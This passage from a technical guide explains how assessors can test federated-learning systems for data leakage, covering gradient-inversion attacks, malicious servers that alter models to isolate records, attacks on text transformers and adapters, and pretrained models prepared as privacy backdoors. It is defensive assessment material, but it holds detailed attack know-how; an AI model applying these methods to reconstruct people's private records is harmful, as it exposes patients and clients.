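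### Choosing the settings

The number of local steps alone isn't enough to judge a reconstruction test. A client that takes 100 steps may have used five batches 20 times each or 100 batches once each. In the second case, the server has 20 times as many records to find, and each record was used in only one step.

Fan and colleagues reviewed federated-learning studies and industrial software, especially in healthcare, to find typical training settings. Batches usually held 16 to 64 records, and clients most often took a single step or one pass over their data. About 70% of the cases started from random parameters, and a smaller share from a model pretrained on other data. An assessor can start from these settings if the operator hasn't fixed its own. If the server controls the settings, it also makes sense to test the most revealing ones that the client's software would accept.

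The test should use the real network, full-size pictures and an attack that suits the data, and it should attack models saved at several stages of training. Du and colleagues tested only search-based attacks on pictures, so their findings don't cover tables or text. The SPEAR attack in the previous section rebuilt whole batches of about 25, although Du and colleagues write that an honest-but-curious server can solve exactly for only a single image, on a shallow network.

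If a search-based attack runs from several random starts, the assessor should pick the result whose gradient most closely matches the client's, because a real server can't compare its results with the original image.

### What the server knows

Du and colleagues sort the assumptions behind published attacks into six levels, according to how hard it would be for a real attacker to meet them:

| Level | What the attacker has | When a real server would have it |
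|---|---|---|
| 0: basic information | The update, the model, the size of each record and the number of records | Almost always |
| 1: priors | General regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours | Always |
| 2: data distribution | Data similar to the client's, for training a generator | Sometimes: public collections of faces exist, but a rare type of scan may have none |
| 3: training details | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes, optimiser | Whenever the server supplies the training program |
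| 4: batch statistics | Averages and spreads from batch normalisation layers | Only if the network has such layers and clients upload the values |
| 5: malicious behaviour | The ability to alter the model or the protocol | When the server is malicious |

Du and colleagues regard levels 0 and 1 as realistic, levels 2 to 4 as strong assumptions and level 5 as excessive. An attack doesn't need every level below its highest one. The 2021 attack by Yin and colleagues, for example, uses levels 0, 1 and 4. An assessor should therefore check separately whether the operator meets each level. Unlike Du and colleagues, Fan and colleagues assume that any server knows the learning rate and batch size.

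Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, group attacks by method. Optimisation-based attacks search for data whose gradients match the client's, and need no outside help. Guo and colleagues consider them the most practical family but find their results unsatisfactory. Generation-based attacks use a generator, and depend on a pre-trained one, extra data or a particular activation function. Analytics-based attacks solve for the data directly. Guo and colleagues find that these work well, but their definition of this family requires a malicious server, which excludes passive exact methods such as SPEAR.

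### What the scores measure

The most common score for pictures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference between the true and rebuilt pixels, then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

At 20 decibels (dB), the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, and at 10 dB it is 32%. Fan and colleagues treat anything below 10 dB as meaningless.

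The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches of the two pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern. For a pair of patches with average brightness μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance σ₁₂ (how far their pixels rise and fall together), it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

Here c and d are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the picture's score is the average over its patches. LPIPS, used in the previous section, compares the features a trained network detects in the two pictures. For tables and text, the strictest score is exact match, the share of records with every value correct.

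A reconstruction can score well even if it loses the private part of the image. Suppose a rebuilt photograph of a document is perfect except for an account number, which is the only secret in it and covers 1% of the picture. The number comes out as grey, with an error of 0.5 at each pixel. The MSE is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the PSNR is 26 dB, which is a high score. Du and colleagues saw this in practice when their attacks recovered the outlines of clocks but not the time, and backgrounds but not the text in front of them.

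A reconstruction can also score badly and still reveal private data. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every pixel is wrong and the PSNR is 0 dB. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, found small shifts of this kind in rebuilt faces whose features were still clear. Exact match has a similar weakness, because it counts a patient record with 19 of 20 columns correct as a failure, even though that record could easily identify the patient.

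An assessor should decide beforehand which details are private, such as a face, a diagnosis or a number, and have people check whether they can make them out in the rebuilt pictures. It also helps to compare the rebuilt pictures with similar ones that the client never used. If they match those nearly as well as they match the client's own pictures, the attack has probably recovered only what all such pictures have in common.

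Average scores can hide how exposed individual pictures are. Du and colleagues counted a picture as exposed if its PSNR was above 18 and its LPIPS below 0.1. For batches of 20 small photographs, the usual search exposed 4% of all pictures, but it exposed the most vulnerable picture in the batch 47.5% of the time. These figures suggest that average scores are not good enough for this kind of attack, at least for batches of this size, although Du and colleagues argue that they are.

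*SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) separates scores for a finished attack from measures that estimate a model's vulnerability before an attack. The vulnerability estimates could help an assessor decide which saved models to test first, but they can't show whether a particular private detail leaks.

### Batch size and image size

Du and colleagues found that, with one local step on an untrained ResNet-18, attacks worked on pictures smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and on batches of fewer than 30, but had difficulty with larger pictures or batches. They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch produces the same gradient.

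This limit doesn't always prevent reconstruction. Fan and colleagues used FedLeak to attack batches of 64 photographs of skin lesions, each 224 pixels square, on a ResNet-10. Each batch contains 9.6 million numbers, while the network has only about 4.9 million parameters, but the reconstructions still averaged 22.2 dB. The server can't be certain that it has found the right batch, but most other batches that fit the gradient presumably look like noise, and favouring smooth images helps to rule them out.

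Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of values in each picture. The bound applies to the total distance between the true and rebuilt batches. This distance would grow at the same rate even if the error at each pixel stayed the same, so the bound doesn't show that individual pictures are rebuilt less accurately. The proof also assumes that the search problem has a smooth objective with a single minimum, which is rarely true for neural networks. The experiments are better evidence that large batches make reconstruction harder.

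### Local steps

Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, tested eight server attacks and one client attack, mostly on clients that made one pass over their data in batches of 10. They concluded that none could effectively breach client data in realistic training. With 100 clients sharing CIFAR-10, the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues produced a few vaguely recognisable pictures. With 10 clients, each holding ten times as much data, it produced only blocks of colour. The clearest pictures came from an attack that adds layers to the model, which an honest-but-curious server can't do. Some attacks had little chance of working in this test. *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, for instance, searched for only 10 pictures, although each update was computed from several hundred.

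Du and colleagues measured how extra training steps affect reconstruction when clients have four or eight pictures and use all of them in every step. On CIFAR-10, the average LPIPS of the usual search rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. However, both their attack and their proof that more steps make reconstruction harder treat the whole update as one gradient. Song and colleagues showed that a server that knows the settings can replay this kind of training exactly, so both results describe a weaker attacker than many real servers would be.

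In a second test by Du and colleagues, clients made one pass over up to 10 batches, and some attackers were given the training details. The details hardly helped. After 10 batches, the LPIPS was 0.143 with them and 0.145 without. That fits Dimitrov and colleagues' results, where simulating the training helped only when clients made repeated passes.

Newer attacks cope much better with repeated passes. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, treat the client's training as a path from the model it received to the model it returned. The server draws a curve w(t) between these two models, computes the gradient of its dummy data at seven points on the curve, and adjusts the data and the curve until the weighted average

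Σᵢ cᵢ · ∇ℓ(w(tᵢ); x, y)

points in the same direction as the client's update. The weights cᵢ come from a standard rule for approximating integrals. Earlier attacks of this type used a single point. In a check with the true data and the true path, even the best single point was about three times as far from the client's average direction as a two-point average.

The table shows PSNR on CIFAR-100, in decibels:

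| Attack | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient at the starting model (2020) | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| One point on a straight line (2023) | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| One point on a curve (2025) | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| Seven points on a curve (2026) | 26.5 | 23.2 |

A reconstruction at 26.5 dB is a close copy of the original picture. These clients trained small networks on tiny pictures and went through the same five batches 20 or 50 times. The result is therefore a warning about clients that make many passes over little data, such as phones. It doesn't show that a server could rebuild thousands of scans from a client that trained on them only once.

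Fan and colleagues' hardest test without added defences is more relevant to a hospital. Each of 100 clients trained a pre-trained network on 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue, making one pass in batches of 16, or about 12 steps. The average quality of FedLeak's reconstructions fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 13.6 dB after 12. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% showed largely the same content, compared with 0.35% for an older attack that uses a generator. Most images stayed private, but a hospital could hardly accept the exposure of a fifth of them.

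Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters makes updates smaller, but Guo and colleagues found that attackers could still rebuild small pictures from them, though not large ones. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, clients trained on 16 small pictures for two to eight steps, and one generator-based attack kept improving as the number of steps increased.

### Training stage and architecture

Du and colleagues trained nine common networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked them throughout with the 2020 method. All were most vulnerable early on. For VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. They concluded that these attacks work only in the early stages of training.

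A 2026 attack by Zhu, Yang and colleagues shows that training a model does not by itself protect client data from reconstruction. The attack matches the direction of the gradient first and then its size. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions averaged about 33 dB across five stages of training, up to a model with 95% accuracy. On larger photographs of faces, they averaged only about 14 dB. The client in these tests trained on one picture for one step, so the results are weak evidence about clients with ordinary batches. For batches of 32 tissue images, Fan and colleagues found that training had a small effect, with 19.6 dB on an untrained network and 17.7 dB on a pre-trained one.

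There is less agreement about why trained models leak less. Guo and colleagues say that different records produce more similar gradients in a trained model, and Fan and colleagues say that a trained model responds less to the client's data. Du and colleagues say almost the opposite, that the gradient changes more sharply with small changes in the input, which makes the search more likely to get stuck. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on any one of these explanations to predict when a model becomes safe.

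Small choices in network design also affect how well an attack works. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers. Du and colleagues cut these connections one at a time in two ResNets, and each cut made the attack much less effective. In GoogLeNet, an attacker who matched only the gradient of one early block, with 2.3% of the parameters, got better pictures than one who matched the whole gradient (an LPIPS of 0.09 against 0.20). FedLeak similarly matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries. Fan and colleagues found that deeper and wider ResNets leaked more, and that a vision transformer leaked less. A test on a simplified network could therefore overstate or understate how much the real one leaks.

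### Where the studies really disagree

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a successful reconstruction. Du and colleagues call a picture with an LPIPS above 0.1 completely unrecognisable. FedLeak's tissue images had an average LPIPS of 0.34, yet volunteers recognised the content of a fifth of them. Ghosh and Bhattacharya's close copies at 26.5 dB had an LPIPS of 0.15, so they would also count as unrecognisable. The cut-off is clearly too strict as a general test of whether a reconstruction breaches privacy, though it may suit the small pictures Du and colleagues looked at.

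Reports also conflict on how well FedLeak works. Fan and colleagues report 23.1 dB for batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures. When Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested it in a common set-up with six other attacks, it reached only 14.0 dB on a single CIFAR-10 picture, which should be easier. They used a different network with random parameters and allowed every attack only a smoothness penalty, which seems to leave out another penalty that FedLeak uses. They tested FedLeak's own protocol separately, so the low score applies only to the common set-up. Even so, the difference is large enough that an assessor who gets a poor result from a reimplementation should try the original code before concluding that a system is safe.

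Results also conflict on clients whose records mostly share one label. Guo and colleagues found them harder to attack, because the gradients look alike. Ghosh and Bhattacharya also got worse reconstructions when they reduced the number of classes from 100 to 10. Fan and colleagues found the reverse, with 18.8 dB for clients with one class of tissue and 17.7 dB for clients with five. This may be because they compared each true image with the most similar reconstruction, which is more likely to match well by chance when all the images look alike.

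### Common testing mistakes

Many tests attack only an untrained model, which usually exaggerates the leak. The result also depends on how the random starting parameters are drawn. On CIFAR-10, Zhu, Yang and colleagues measured 37.9 dB for the 2020 attack with one common method and 22.7 dB with another. An assessor should initialize the model as the system does, then repeat the attack later in training.

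Another mistake is to assume that results from clients that take one step hold for FedAvg. The attack by Zhu, Yang and colleagues scored 21.6 dB on a single face after one step but 15.0 dB after two, no better than an older attack. It is also a mistake to run a one-step attack on a client that took many steps and report the attack's failure as evidence of safety.

If a test gives the attacker the exact statistics of the client's batch, it should be checked against what clients actually upload. Batch normalisation layers usually store running averages of these statistics. After one training step, a server that knows the old averages can work out the batch's statistics from the new ones, but after many steps the averages combine statistics from many batches. Some systems keep the averages on the client, and others replace batch normalisation with a different kind of layer.

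A few hand-picked images can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. The assessor should draw records at random, add some that would be especially harmful to expose, and report every result. If an attack rebuilds none of 20 randomly chosen images, each from a separate update, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 images with no successes.

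## Testing what a server gains by altering the model it sends

In the tests so far, the server attacked updates from a model it had not altered, and large batches protected most records because the gradient mixes their contributions. A malicious server can remove much of this protection by choosing model parameters that keep the contributions of individual records separate in the gradient. The client still runs its usual program on the same data with the same batch size.

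To measure what the server gains, an assessor can run the client on the same records with the system's real model and with an altered one, then compare how much each update reveals about them. The assessor has to choose the altered model carefully, because each attack works only on certain networks and kinds of training.

### Separating records with thresholds

Fowl and colleagues showed in 2022 how to separate the pictures in a batch by a simple measurement such as average brightness. As Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, the server puts a fully connected layer at the start of the model and makes every neuron measure the picture's brightness. The neurons differ only in their biases, which set the brightness threshold at which each one fires.

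Suppose a client has three pictures with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and two neurons have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron fires for the two brighter pictures, so its gradient is the sum of their contributions. The second fires only for the brightest. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first leaves only the middle picture's contribution. If the middle picture contributes −0.5 to the bias gradient and the brightest −0.3, the two neurons' bias gradients are −0.8 and −0.3, and their difference is −0.5. The same subtraction on the weight gradients leaves −0.5 times the middle picture, so dividing that by −0.5 gives the picture. The darkest picture activates neither neuron, so the server would need another threshold below 0.2 to recover it.

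This works only if a picture contributes the same amount to both neurons. The server also writes the next layer, so it can make that layer treat all the neurons alike.

The thresholds divide the range of brightness into bins, and the server recovers a picture exactly when the picture is alone in its bin. Suppose there are k bins, a picture is equally likely to land in any of them, and the batch contains n pictures. Take one picture. Each of the other n − 1 pictures misses its bin with probability 1 − 1/k. If the pictures are independent, the chance that they all miss is

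(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the expected share of the batch that the server recovers. For 64 pictures, it is about 37% with 64 bins and 78% with 256 bins. The server will rarely recover the whole batch in one round, though. Even with 256 bins, the chance that all 64 pictures land in separate bins is about 1 in 5,500.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which treats every pattern of occupied bins as equally likely and gives about 25% and 64% for the same two cases. Pictures that fall into bins independently share them less often than that formula implies, so it should underestimate the attack's success. However, the rates measured in the paper differed from the formula by only 3.5% on average, perhaps because pictures in a real attack are not equally likely to fall into each bin. It is safer for an assessor to count how many of the client's own records are alone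 in their bins than to rely on either formula.

To space the bins well, the server needs to know roughly how brightness varies in the client's data. It also needs a measurement that differs between records. The records x₁ = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) from the earlier example both average 0.5, so no brightness threshold could separate them, although a threshold on their second value would. The extra layer is probably the greatest obstacle, because most image networks don't start with a fully connected layer, and a client whose software fixes the architecture would not accept one.

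### Neurons that fire for a single record

Boenisch and colleagues (2023) gave each neuron its own random weights and made the neurons hard to activate, so that more of them activate for only one record, which the server can recover exactly. To recover pictures from a convolutional network, the server also sets the convolutional layers to pass the picture through unchanged. Gong, Zhang and colleagues point out that this works only if the pixel values are never negative. Many systems rescale pictures so that the average pixel is zero, and ReLU then sets about half of the values to zero.

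Like an honest-but-curious server, a malicious one that relies on this method can't isolate a record surrounded by others. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, worked out how much this matters. If n records with d columns lie at random in a ball, the expected number that the server can isolate grows no faster than

n^((d − 1)/(d + 1))

With two columns, the formula equals the cube root of n, so a batch eight times as large gives the server at most about twice as many records. With thousands of columns, the exponent is close to 1 and the formula hardly limits the attack. It therefore explains the attack's poor results on narrow tables better than it explains why the attack also weakens on pictures. Diana and colleagues suggest that real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, which is plausible.

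### Amplifying one target

Wen and colleagues (2022) targeted one record in a batch instead of trying to recover them all, and did not change the architecture. Their attack uses the same last-layer error signals that reveal labels. For each class, a record's signal is p − 1 if the record belongs to that class and p if it doesn't, where p is the probability the model gives the class. The server alters the last layer so that only the target class's signal reaches the earlier layers and the model gives that class a probability near zero. If p is 0.0001, a record from the target class contributes −0.9999, while 255 records from other classes together contribute about 0.03. The gradient is then almost the same as for a batch of one, so the server can run an ordinary gradient-matching search on it.

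If the batch contains several records from the target class, the server also has to separate them by some feature, moving the model's decision boundary until only one record stands out. To do this, it must estimate how the feature is distributed. Diana and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues assume a bell curve, which may suit images but not tables, where many columns hold only categories or yes/no values.

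Gong, Wang and colleagues say the attack recovers one picture from a batch of 256. The other attacks recover more, but a server that wants one particular patient's scan doesn't need the rest. They also describe SEER, a later attack that trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, so that a record with a chosen property, such as being the brightest picture in the batch, dominates the gradient. SEER also recovers one picture per batch, from batches of up to 512, and needs data similar to the client's to train the decoder.

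### Searching over several rounds

Diana and colleagues combined thresholds with a search. All the neurons share one set of random weights, which gives every record a position on a single line. Each neuron's bias marks a cut on that line, corresponding to a hyperplane (a flat boundary in many dimensions) in the space of possible records. After the first round, the server compares the gradients at neighbouring cuts, which match if no record lies between them. Where the gradients differ, there is at least one record, and the server places new cuts there in the next round. It keeps dividing the occupied slices until they are narrower than a chosen width, then works along the line, subtracting the records it has already found.

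The server doesn't need to know how the data is distributed, only the range of possible values. When the layer had 1,000 neurons and the client held 512 ImageNet photographs, the attack recovered 0.2% of them after one round, 36% after two, 78% after three, 97% after five and all of them after ten. It also recovered complete sets of 1,024 photographs in ten rounds.

Diana and colleagues compared their search with the attack by Boenisch and colleagues on a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows the share of the client's pictures that each attack recovered:

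| Pictures | Boenisch, 1 round | Boenisch, 20 rounds | Search, 1 round | Search, 2 rounds | Search, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 67% | 88% | 32% | 96% | 100% |
| 128 | 45% | 71% | 5% | 85% | 100% |
| 512 | 7% | 35% | 0.7% | 47% | 98.5% |

The older attack works better if the server has only one round, though it had the advantage of tuning, which Diana and colleagues note takes representative data. With more rounds, the search works much better because it uses results from earlier rounds, while the older attack draws new random neurons each time. The gap was even larger on a 561-column table of smartphone motion-sensor readings. The search recovered 71% of a client's 4,096 records after 10 rounds and nearly all of them after 50, while the older attack recovered about 2% after 50.

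The search assumes that the client computes one gradient on the same complete dataset in every round. A hospital that takes part throughout training could fit this assumption. A phone that joins once is exposed to only one round, and if a client draws a fresh random batch each time, its gradients would change with the batch as well as with the model. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting how often the server may query the same client on the same data.

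### Certifying that a record is real

The 2025 search can't determine whether a slice contains one record or several. If it stops too early, it returns a blend of records. A person would recognise a blend of two photographs, but a blend of two census records may look like an ordinary row. If an attacker has 1,000 correct rows and 400 false ones and can't tell them apart, the count of correct rows greatly overstates what the attacker has learned.

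*No More Guessing*, by largely the same researchers, adds a test that the server can run without knowing the true data. The test uses a slice's vector, which is the sum of the contributions of all the records in that slice. In the next round, the server divides the slice into smaller ones and changes the later layers of the model, so that each record contributes a different amount from before. The old vector is some combination of the new ones if every smaller slice contains at most one record, but almost certainly isn't if two records still share a slice.

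Suppose the same two records, x₁ = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), contribute with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 in one round, giving the old vector (0.34, 0.48, 0.38), and with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 in the next. If a new cut separates them, the new vectors are (0.04, 0.18, 0.08) and (0.32, 0.04, 0.24). The old vector equals 2.5 times the first plus 0.75 times the second, so the server can tell it has isolated both records. If they still share a slice, the only new vector is (0.36, 0.22, 0.32), and no multiple of it equals the old one.

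The proof assumes that no record in the slice is a combination of the others. This assumption fails if the client has two identical records or if a slice contains more records than the table has columns. Slices could be that large early in the search on a narrow table, but this doesn't seem to have caused trouble in the tests.

In the main test, a client held 2,048 census records from California, and the model predicted income. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, produced no false ones, and had certified every record by round 12. The 2025 search needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the ideal stopping distance. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones.

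On a table of house sales with only 18 columns, the new attack also recovered every record within 11 rounds. The old attack, with a badly chosen stopping distance, never recovered more than 1,000 records and returned about 420 false ones. On the smartphone readings, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering the full dataset.

The server also recovers the value the model is learning to predict, which for the census data is the person's income. Once it has the rest of the record, it looks for the income that would produce the record's contribution to the gradient, and with the usual squared-error loss there is only one such value.

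These results contradict the impression that tables are safer than pictures because nobody can judge the reconstructions by eye. They are strongest for FedSGD. In a further test, clients with 1,024 census records trained for several local steps, and the attack ran for 30 rounds. The table gives the number of correct records, with false ones in brackets:

| Passes over the data | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
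|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 (18) | 803 (47) | 804 (182) |
| 2 | 419 (20) | 647 (57) | 863 (116) |
| 3 | 324 (29) | 521 (68) | 761 (136) |
| 5 | 259 (27) | 403 (68) | 547 (138) |

Even in the worst case for the attacker, with five passes and 40 local steps, the attack recovered a quarter of the records. The certificate is no longer reliable in this case, because the model changes during local training and those changes can look like a record. The clients also used a very low learning rate, which keeps the cuts almost still. A server that sets the learning rate could choose one this low, but a client that insists on a normal rate would probably expose fewer records.

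### Reaching pictures through a later layer

In most image networks, the fully connected layer comes late, so a threshold attack recovers only activations, the numbers the earlier layers computed from the picture. ARES, the attack by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, reconstructs the picture from these activations without adding any layers.

The server first uses threshold bins in the existing fully connected layer to separate the activations of different pictures. It then treats the earlier layers as roughly linear:

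h ≈ μ(Wx + b)

Here x is the picture, h is its activations, W and b describe the combined effect of the earlier layers, and μ is a scaling factor that allows for ReLU. If h contains fewer useful numbers than x, many pictures fit. ARES chooses among them by assuming that the picture is compressible. JPEG files are small because a photograph is close to a sum of relatively few wave patterns. In symbols, x = Ψα, where Ψ holds the patterns and most of the amounts in α are close to zero. The server looks for the α that minimises

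‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μWΨα − μb‖₂

The first term adds up the absolute values in α and so favours pictures built from few patterns. The second measures how badly the picture fits the activations. This is sparse recovery, which works when different compressible pictures give clearly different activations, so the server chooses the parameters of the earlier layers to keep those activations distinct.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested ARES on five collections of pictures, using a network with two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. The scores are average PSNR in decibels, and the last column is for the 2022 threshold attack on the same network:

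| Pictures | ARES, batch of 32 | ARES, batch of 64 | ARES, batch of 256 | 2022 attack, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 105.3 | 94.2 | 42.4 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 37.1 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 | 14.9 |
| Skin lesions | 120.9 | 70.0 | 37.7 | 15.0 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 106.6 | 67.4 | 33.1 | 15.1 |

At 100 dB, the typical error is 0.001% of the brightness range, so the copies are practically exact. Gong, Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as up to sevenfold, but ratios of decibels mean little because the scale is logarithmic. For 256 ImageNet pictures, the 27 dB difference means the squared error is about 470 times smaller. They also report recovery rates, which count the pictures that are alone in a bin, regardless of how accurately they are rebuilt.

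The test network was probably an easy target. Its first layer turns the three colour values of each pixel into 12 numbers, so even if ReLU sets half of them to zero, the remaining activations outnumber the picture's colour values. Many larger networks shrink the picture several times before the fully connected layer, which leaves the server far less information for reconstructing it. The theoretical guarantee is also inconclusive. Gong, Zhang and colleagues convert an error bound of 0.25 into a minimum of 54 dB, which is correct only if brightness runs from 0 to 255. The bound seems to apply to rescaled pictures with a spread of about 1, for which an error of 0.25 is large. An assessor should therefore run ARES on the system's real network instead of relying on these scores.

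ARES also works on sound. It scored 58.6 dB on batches of 32 recordings of spoken digits and 45.8 dB on batches of 64. With some other activation functions, it still recovered more than 90% of a batch of 32. For one of them, ELU, the server has to set a constant inside the function so that it behaves exactly like ReLU. Client software that fixes the architecture might not allow that. Under FedAvg, Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested only local batches of 8. In those tests, ARES scored about twice as many decibels as the 2022 attack on the convolutional network.

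They also tried ARES against five defences:

- **Fewer bits per number.** On batches of 32 ImageNet pictures, ARES scored about five times as many decibels as the 2022 attack on the convolutional network, and 1.35 times as many on a fully connected one. The pictures got worse as the client used fewer bits.
- **Sending only the largest entries of the gradient.** The corresponding ratios were 3 and 1.12, and the pictures got worse as the client sent fewer entries.
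- **Noise.** The ratios were 2.5 and 1.14. At a privacy budget of 10, which is a weak form of differential privacy, the pictures still reached about 20 dB. Stronger noise made the trained model much less accurate.
- **Transforming the pictures before training.** ARES scored 86.8 dB on batches of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures. This compares its results with the transformed pictures, so it shows that the server gets whatever the client trained on, which may not be the original.
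- **Secure aggregation.** With ten clients, ARES scored 53.7 dB for 320 pictures in total and 51.9 dB for 640. The server had to send each client a different model, so the result doesn't apply where clients can make sure that they all received the same one.

The first three results mostly compare ARES with an older attack. They show that ARES is stronger, but not how much compression would make the pictures unrecognisable.

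### Language models and adapters

In *Decepticons* (2023), Fowl and colleagues adapted the threshold method to transformers that process text. A transformer already contains fully connected layers, so the server can turn these into bins without adding layers. It recovers tokens instead of pictures, and has to work out which sentence each token came from and in what order. The altered attention layers mark every token with a code for its sentence, and the model's own position information gives the order. The attack needs control of the transformer's parameters and an update that includes the gradients of the fully connected layers.

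Clients that fine-tune a large model often train only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and freeze the rest. PEFTLeak (Sami and colleagues, 2025) targets vision transformers, which process a picture as square patches, much like tokens. The server designs the parameters so that the adapters' gradients reveal individual patches. In tests for *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, PEFTLeak scored 16.3 dB on single CIFAR-10 pictures and 14.4 dB on batches of 32. The scores are low but hardly fall as the batch grows, because the server separates patches instead of searching for a whole batch.

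PEFTLeak works only if the altered parameters stay as the server set them. When clients trained over many rounds with FedAvg, both its reconstructions and the model's accuracy collapsed. This result comes from researchers promoting a rival attack, and a server could send freshly altered parameters each round. Even so, an assessor should test PEFTLeak over the number of local steps that clients actually take.

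### Pretrained models that capture training data

Many federated systems start from a model that someone else has trained. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that whoever supplies this model can prepare it to store the data that others later use to fine-tune it. When a training record activates one of the prepared neurons, the training step writes the record into the neuron's weights and lowers its bias so far that later records don't activate it. Anyone who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can recover the record by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

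This gives the server a way around one limit of the attacks above, which mostly work best when clients take a single step. The record stays in place while the client continues training, so the server may be able to read it from the model the client returns. The attacker could also be an outsider who published the model and later obtains the fine-tuned version. The attacker must control the starting parameters, and clients must train the layers that contain the prepared neurons. If clients freeze those layers and train only adapters, the neurons can't record anything.

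### Prescribing an architecture that leaks

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* describes a server that only asks clients to use a slightly unusual architecture and sends no malicious parameters. The clients fine-tune a vision transformer with LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights. A vision transformer uses positional embeddings, lists of numbers that encode where each patch belongs in the picture. LoRA fine-tuning normally freezes these embeddings, so the gradient contains little information about position, and reconstructed images often have their patches in the wrong places.

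The server prescribes a model with trainable positional embeddings in every block of the transformer. It uses the gradients of these embeddings to work out where the image patches belong, and a generator trained on similar pictures to fill in realistic detail. The change adds almost no computation and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 97.8%, so clients would have no obvious reason to object.

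The table gives the PSNR of the generator-based attack on CIFAR-10 with and without the trainable embeddings:

| Client's training | Ordinary embeddings | Trainable embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, one step | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Four pictures, one step | 12.1 | 21.0 |
| 16 pictures, two to eight steps | 10.8–11.0 | 13.1–13.6 |

The score with trainable embeddings fell to 13.7 for one-step batches of 16 and to 11.8 for batches of 32. On single 128×128-pixel photographs of faces, the embeddings raised the score from 11.7 to 19.5. The attack therefore mainly endangers clients that send a gradient after one step on a handful of pictures. It also assumes that the server knows the labels.

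The result depends on the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The main tests started both matrices with random values. The score for single pictures was 23.5 dB with the standard method, which starts one matrix at zero. With a newer method, LoRA-One, it was 10.3 dB, no better than without the trainable embeddings. A server that prescribes the architecture would probably choose the starting values too.

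The study classes its server as honest-but-curious because the server announces the architecture and then follows the protocol. A check for suspicious parameters would find nothing wrong with this model, so an assessor needs to ask why each trainable part is there and repeat the reconstruction test with any unusual part frozen.

### Choosing and running the attacks

The table lists the conditions that the main attacks need. An assessor can rule out an attack only if the client's software prevents at least one of the conditions for that attack, not just because the operator has no plans to create them.

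| Attack | Network | Client's training | What the server must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (Fowl, 2022) | A fully connected ReLU layer at the start, which the server usually has to add | One step; a version for several steps also changes the activation function | Roughly how brightness, or a similar measurement, varies |
| Single-record neurons (Boenisch, 2023) | The same layer at the start, or earlier layers that can pass the data through | One step | Some representative data, for tuning |
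| Amplified target (Wen, 2022) | A classifier | One step | How a feature varies, if several records share the target's class |
| Search over rounds (Diana, 2025) | As for single-record neurons | One step on the same full dataset, in several rounds | The range of the inputs |
| Certified search (*No More Guessing*, 2026) | Fully connected layers with ReLU | As above; several steps reduce the yield | The range of the inputs |
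| ARES (2026) | A fully connected layer at any depth, with ReLU or a function that the server can make behave like it | One step, or a few passes over a small batch | How the inputs are scaled, and that they are compressible |
| Prescribed embeddings (2026) | A vision transformer with trainable positional embeddings | One step on a few pictures | The labels, and a generator for similar pictures |

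For a hospital or bank that trains on tabular data, the certified search is the most informative test because it shows how many records the server could recover and confirm as correct. The assessor should run it for as many rounds as a real client would join. For image networks, ARES is a better starting point, and Wen and colleagues' attack is worth adding if exposing even one person's data would be serious.

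Numerical precision can also affect the result. Diana and colleagues ran their main tests in double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits, while most training uses 7 or fewer. When they repeated the tests in single precision, the search still recovered over 98% of the records in most settings, but rounding sometimes kept it from completing a batch. The assessor should run the attack on the numbers the client sends, after any rounding or compression, and should count false records as well as correct ones.

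## Testing whether the server can detect a record, a trait or a typical example

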